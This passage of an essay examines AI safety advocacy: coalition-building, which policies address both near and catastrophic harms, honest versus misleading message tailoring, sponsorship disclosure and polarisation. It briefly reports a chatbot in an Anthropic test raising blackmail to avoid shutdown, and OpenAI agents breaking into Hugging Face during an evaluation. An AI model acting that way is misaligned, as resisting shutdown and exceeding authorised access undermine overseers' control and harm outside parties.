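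Churches that worry mainly about chatbots and children could get what they want even sooner. *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, by Common Sense Media, reports that New York has enacted laws on AI companions and AI-generated abuse images, and that several other states have passed AI safety laws. In November 2025, Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. None of this limits how powerful a model a company may train, and it wouldn't even have helped the Texas pastor's friend if that friend was an adult.

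Garcia later joined the Future of Life Institute's campaign for broader safety standards, so a partial win doesn't always end a person's involvement. Churches that regard superintelligence as idolatry would still object to it after a child-safety law passed. A campaigner would do better to raise that objection directly than to wait for worry about chatbots to lead to it.

Opponents of data centres come closest to slowing advanced AI, because companies need computing power to train it. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026), campaigners in North Carolina have helped pass at least 17 local moratoria, and others in Pennsylvania have prompted a bill for a three-year pause on permits. A local ban may just move a data centre to the next county. A national moratorium would have a much larger effect, though companies could still build abroad.

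The neighbours' complaints also have cheaper remedies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Four Cheers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* mentions President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to keep data centres from raising household energy costs. If developers covered those costs and recycled their water, many residents would have less reason to object, but the data centres could still train the same models.

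### A pause for everyone

By contrast, PauseAI US, the American counterpart of the volunteer movement, welcomes people with any worry about AI provided they agree with its proposed solutions, organiser Felix de Simone told Transformer. Its supporters include artists angry about copyright, actors worried about digital copies, and climate activists, while most of its leaders fear human extinction above all. Its invitation to a lobbying conference in April 2026 listed the first purpose as "To prevent AI from destroying the world" (PauseAI US).

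A coalition built around a shared demand, such as a pause, largely avoids the problem of whether worry about a near harm carries over to catastrophic risk. An illustrator who supports a pause because of lost commissions strengthens that demand as much as someone who fears extinction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues for a similar coalition, built by going to unions, churches and town halls to find shared goals.

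But a pause would help these groups less than it seems to. It would stop companies from training more powerful models, which would protect the illustrator from next year's image generator, but clients could still use the current one instead of hiring an illustrator. A pause also would not pay anyone for past copying or make today's chatbots safe for children. Members who joined because of those harms would still want other measures.

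Leicht expects such a coalition to break up over its demands. He argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and may feel betrayed when leaders change it, but AI safety policy has to change as the technology does. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be unworkable today. He also thinks that neighbouring causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, would take over the movement because they are easier to explain. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that safety advocates and other critics of AI often disagree about the facts on, for example, data centres' water use.

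Leicht's own example partly favours PauseAI US. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people who had very different reasons for making the same demand, and it won. The UK Independence Party faded afterwards, which he takes as a sign that such a coalition can't move on to another issue. That is a serious problem if the demand is a small first step, but less so if it is what campaigners most want. Even then, a pause would need defenders for as long as it lasted.

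Leicht would prefer separate groups for young people, workers or artists, each with its own issue. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly argues that the movement should take positions only on policies it needs, such as controls on computing power. Separate groups are less likely to capture one another, but they are also easier to win over one at a time with concessions. The White House's June offer would test either arrangement, since it gives actors and parents a reason to accept and people worried about catastrophe a reason to refuse.

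### Which policies serve both ends

Trippenbach and colleagues list measures that could follow from public anger about suicides linked to chatbots and also help prevent catastrophe: safety testing before release, independent audits, liability, and rules on transparency and whistleblowers. They admit that campaigns could achieve only age restrictions or symbolic bans. The table adds other demands that campaigners have made, and the judgements in it are my own.

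| Policy | Use against near harms | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for training data | Pays creators | Almost none |
| Age checks on chatbots | Protects some children | None |
| Limits on a data centre's water and power | Protects neighbours | Little, unless they restrict building nationally |
| Safety testing | Finds chatbots that encourage self-harm | High, if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
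| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns of injury | High, if it covers events inside companies |
| Independent oversight | Checks companies' claims | High, if inspectors can see unreleased models and stop them |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Some, but no company could pay for a global disaster |
| A ban on superintelligence | Prevents some future job losses | High, if governments can enforce it |

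Policies address both near harms and catastrophic risks only if they are written to cover both. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm requires many conversations with it. Testing whether a model can break out of a secure computer requires security specialists, who need access before the company starts using the model internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so tests required only before public release would have come too late.

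In 2025 California's legislature passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Concern about children may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general, but the chatbot law did not cover the most advanced models, so the legislature needed a second law for them.

A parents' petition could ask for both by calling for an independent body that tests chatbots for harm to children, has access to models before companies use them internally, and can stop the dangerous ones. Parents would have a good reason of their own to sign, and age checks alone would not meet their demand.

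## When does tailoring become misleading?

A campaigner who fears that AI could cause human extinction can write a petition about chatbots that contains no false statements. A parent who signs it may still feel tricked on learning that extinction was the campaigner's real worry. Whether that complaint is fair depends mostly on what the petition asks for and what the campaigner does with the signature.

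### Four practices

The mildest form of tailoring is choosing which true concern to mention first. PauseAI's spokespeople do this when they begin with AI that people already see around them. PauseAI tells its spokespeople that their playbook "deliberately highlights a subset" of its positions, but the subset includes the warning that nobody knows how to make these systems safe, so anyone who listens to the end hears what the speaker fears most.

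Leaving out the main concern is more serious. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds about AI, but their boldest warning was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests' warning may well have been true, but listeners usually assume that someone who warns them about a danger has picked the worst one.

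A campaigner could also tell two groups incompatible things, such as promising artists a ban on image generators while assuring software companies that only superintelligence would be restricted. There seems to be no clear known case of this among AI safety groups. The closest is probably that of Johnnie Moore, who told President Trump that America must win the AI race and five months later called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But he may have changed his mind, and a letter with many signers is usually a compromise.

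The worst form of tailoring is saying things the speaker does not believe. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, someone posted *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*. One commenter objected to manipulating "religious beliefs we don't share" and thought the most thoughtful readers would notice. The poster promised to seriously consider dropping the idea. A Christian commenter doubted the idea would work anyway, because churches interested in the end of the world already have their own views about it.

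An atheist can still mention the golden calf to a church, and can honestly say, "Your scriptures warn against trusting in what you have made." Saying "our scriptures" would be a lie.

### Swapping the leaflets

A simple test is to give illustrators and pastors each other's leaflets and ask whether anyone feels deceived. This would quickly expose incompatible promises, but it would miss anything both leaflets omit, such as the fact that the campaigner's main worry is extinction. Readers should therefore also see what the campaign tells its own supporters. Asking readers whether they would still sign would help too, because people can dislike a leaflet written for someone else without having been misled.

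Some campaigners have already published both the material they give their audience and their private notes, so the two can be compared. Alon Torres offers a briefing for lawmakers and a one-page card of private notes for meetings, labelled "Not intended for distribution". The *AI Safety Briefing* opens with superintelligence and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. The *Cheat Sheet* lists the same estimate under "key stats to drop" and advises accepting a coffee, because "you're building a relationship". A legislator who found the card might be uncomfortable with the tactics but would not find a hidden agenda.

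The verdicts in this table are judgements, since they don't come from asking real readers.

| Text | Compared with | Would readers feel deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's sample letter to a climate group | Its playbook for all speakers | Probably not, because both warn of catastrophe |
| The Religious Voices curriculum for Muslims | The curriculum for Christians | Probably not, because one website offers both |
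| Torres's briefing for lawmakers | Torres's private notes | Probably not |
| The quoted lines from FLI's Protect What's Human advertisements | FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence | Some would |
| The website for Christians | The forum discussion about it | Probably yes |

FLI's advertisements are the hardest case. In them, FLI calls for "common-sense safety standards", and a viewer in Kentucky who supports those standards may get them. The viewer would have a much stronger complaint if FLI later counted that support as support for a ban.

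Some critics object to message testing. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt's charge that safety groups test narratives and target messages in order to manipulate opinion. Testing a true message doesn't make it false, but repeated testing can lead a campaign to leave things out. If messages that mention extinction keep scoring badly, the campaign has more reason to cut the mention with each revision.

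Testing messages can also reward exaggeration. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story, describes a video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz about a chatbot that raised the idea of blackmail as a way to stay switched on during one of Anthropic's tests. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

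### The case for saying it plainly

Soares thinks people who fear extinction should say so to everyone. Soares argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. Soares also thinks that raising other concerns instead makes people suspicious. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have more or less required annual safety reports from AI companies, and Soares finds it odd that anyone who expected everybody to die would propose something so mild.

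In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky add two practical reasons. Remedies for deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism mostly don't stop companies from building superintelligence, and there may not be enough time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

Much of the evidence comes from advance readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a distant personal connection to them also responded well. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at the time none would do so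 in public. Their reluctance suggests that politicians still saw a risk in saying these things publicly, even when they agreed.

The public commitments that ControlAI won from legislators are better evidence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that one in three of the British parliamentarians she met backed a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

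She tailored her presentation a good deal, choosing the order carefully but leaving nothing out. She found that simply announcing "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the reply "How so?", which puts the burden of proof on an unknown adviser. Instead, she would show the 2023 statement and its signers, explain who they were, and only then discuss how AI systems work.

SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from a single defeat. Soares had urged its drafters to be explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that it was slightly too controversial already. Soares concluded that it was too timid, citing statements by Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance that treated AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. In terms of probability:

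new odds = old odds × (chance of a veto if the bill was too timid / chance of a veto if it was too bold)

If a veto was about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and neither of them should have changed their mind. Soares makes the same point in words.

### Replies from people who would begin elsewhere

One reader commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued that talk of software taking the planet apart gets blank stares, whereas talk of jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power might "open that door" to a later conversation about extinction.

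A commenter from PauseAI used to believe this too, by analogy with people who give up meat for the environment and later accept the moral argument. PauseAI got the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now thinks extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does, including protests about smaller matters such as a company's broken promises.

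This is rare first-hand evidence about artists, though it is only one person's recollection. The posts may have been badly written, and a Facebook group can ignore a post for many reasons. Still, the account suggests that a shared enemy is not enough to recruit illustrators.

Another reader agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may keep their real objections to themselves. A third pointed out that not everyone holds the view in the book's title, so speaking plainly requires different speakers to say different things. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely would mislead people by sounding as certain as Soares.

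The two sides disagree mainly about whether the catastrophe has to come up at all, and less about what to mention first. Soares's test is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue", which a speaker can do ten minutes into a talk. A reasonable rule would be for campaigners to start with the audience's concerns and name their own main fear before asking for anything. Extinction scores poorly in message tests, which is a reason to mention it later but only a weak reason to hide it. A thirty-second advertisement may not have room for it, but the sign-up page does.

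### Who pays the speaker

Safety groups pay online creators because their own channels reach few people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The eight-week Frame Fellowship required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. FLI had funded 30 media projects by April 2026.

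On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells creators that they must disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". In September 2026 the page also listed the subjects FLI most wanted covered, including loss of control over advanced AI. Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025) explains the general American principle that viewers should know when money or benefits lie behind an opinion. FLI's own requirement matters because the federal rules mainly concern endorsements of products, and it is less clear how they apply to a nonprofit that pays for a video about AI policy.

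A label such as "supported by FLI" shows viewers who paid but not what the sponsor wants. "Paid for by FLI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence" would show both and take two more seconds.

Sponsorship also makes it harder to tell whose main concern a message leaves out. ControlAI paid for an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, in which Hank Green discussed the 2023 statement on extinction. According to fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), Green read the statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". The essay is hostile and wrongly denies that several Nobel laureates signed the statement, but it acknowledges that the video's link led to a ControlAI page with "extinction" in its first sentence.

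If its account of the video is right, viewers did not hear the sponsor's greatest fear, but they may have heard something close to the presenter's own view. Green told the Washington Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He would have been free to leave extinction out of his own argument, but dropping the word from a statement other people signed is harder to defend because it changes what they said.

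The AI industry pays creators too. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes offers of $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. A staff member at the marketing agency said the aim was to shift the debate subtly. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some creators refused and that experts worried viewers would mistake paid political messages for lifestyle advice. Plunkett (2026), in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, puts AI companies' own deals with creators at up to $600,000. Safety groups can't criticise this convincingly unless their own sponsorship of creators is easy to see.

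### Borrowed voices

Funding for religious projects raises a different worry. A bishop's warning carries weight because people take it as the bishop's own judgement. If a secular think tank suggested the subject, paid for the meeting and briefed the participants, critics can say that the think tank used the bishop's authority to spread its own message.

FLI's staff take part in this work directly. Its religion lead, Will Jones, led sessions for the African bishops in Nairobi and gave the welcome remarks at the Latter-day Saint gathering in Salt Lake City. FLI's president sat on a panel with Johnnie Moore at the event where Moore launched the evangelical letter to Trump. Campaigners are also open about why clergy are useful. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety nonprofit, says that faith really guides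 some members of Congress, especially on the right, so religious leaders have influence with them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it wants to help religious groups voice "faith-specific concerns", and its grant terms let each group choose its own red lines. There is some evidence that it tolerates disagreement. FLI publicised the evangelical letter even though it called for America to win the AI race, which FLI regards as reckless. One of its grants also pays The Gospel Coalition to discuss theologically sound uses of AI.

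A funder can shape a debate without telling its grantees what to say. Suppose 100 religious groups apply for money, 30 of them already want to prohibit superintelligence, and the funder gives grants to 15 of those 30. Every grantee sincerely sets its own position, yet the public hears 15 well-funded groups argue for prohibition and almost nothing from the 70 that didn't already support it. Grantees that want their grants renewed also have a reason to avoid annoying the funder. The same problems arise when the funder is religious. Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good gives grants to groups that adapt its ethical framework, although a Catholic university at least shares a faith with many of the people it funds.

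Disclosure would solve part of this. The Institute for Security and Technology named the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the headline when it launched the Religious Voices project, so any pastor who saw the announcement could take the funding into account. FLI's *2025 Grants* page lists support for Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company HITRECORD, the Latter-day Saint initiative and a family-policy institute. On the same page, FLI disclaims editorial control over one grantee's reporting, and it could usefully do the same for the others. Someone who hears an actor, a Latter-day Saint scholar and a conservative family advocate all warn about AI may assume they are independent sources. They may all be sincere, but the listener should know that they share a funder.

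### Being found out

In September 2026, many people first heard warnings that AI researchers had been making for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people saw his post as a blunder or marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market launch, though Geoffrey Hinton and others had long given similar figures in public.

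People suspected a motive when they suddenly came across these views, even though nobody had hidden them. A campaign that had talked only about chatbots would find that suspicion harder to answer, because it would have chosen not to mention its main fear.

In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. If AI campaigns work the same way, naming extinction could lose a campaign some signatures at first but make it more believable later. The comparison is loose, because health authorities start with a public role that campaign groups don't have.

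Funding can also damage trust. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* gives the example of a tobacco company paying for messages about lung cancer, which people would naturally doubt even if they were true. FLI has no product to sell, so it would lose much less trust by disclosing its funding than by having someone else reveal it.

### Fear without a remedy

Plain speaking can also frighten people without giving them anything they can do about the risk. One reader of Soares's essay described people who learn about AI risk and quickly become disillusioned by how little they can influence it. The risk-communication review similarly notes that a campaign urging people to get vaccinated will fail if they can't afford the vaccine, and may end up blaming them.

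The review also lists reacting badly to fear as one of the public's habits, but the evidence from health is more encouraging. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages involving more than 27,000 people. The messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

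Most of those studies concerned dangers that people could reduce themselves, for example by giving up smoking. An illustrator can't avoid superintelligence on their own, so a campaigner can honestly offer only a small part in a collective effort, such as calling a representative, along with a realistic account of what it might achieve. A PauseAI volunteer who replied to the discouraged reader did this well, admitting to being "very bad at grassroots organizing" but reporting a new local chapter and some effect on a congressional office.

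After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed alarming rhetoric from "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. One case can't show that the book caused the attack, and even if it had, that would not make the book's warning false. But the attack is a strong reason for campaigners to condemn violence whenever they describe the danger, and to offer lawful ways to respond.

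### If one party adopts the issue

Climate change shows how far an issue can divide the parties. In Gallup polls analysed by the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap, about 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in 2001 thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were about 70% and 29%, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 41.

AI has not split the American public this way. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing factions instead of two sides, and FLI's Ben Cumming boasts of a cause that unites Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. But the pressure towards a split is growing. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack safety advocates as "doomers", and David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit promoting AI fairness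 and accountability, says that money on both sides has polarised the field, so policymakers now either embrace AI safety or resist it.

Honest tailoring may help prevent a partisan split. ControlAI calls itself strictly non-partisan and briefs American lawmakers across the political spectrum on the same risk. A campaign can also send a conservative pastor to one audience and a union organiser to another, provided both describe the same danger and ask for the same law. This approach becomes riskier when each speaker wins applause by attacking the other's party. Those speeches will end up online, where the pastor's congregation can watch the organiser's and decide that the cause belongs to the other side.
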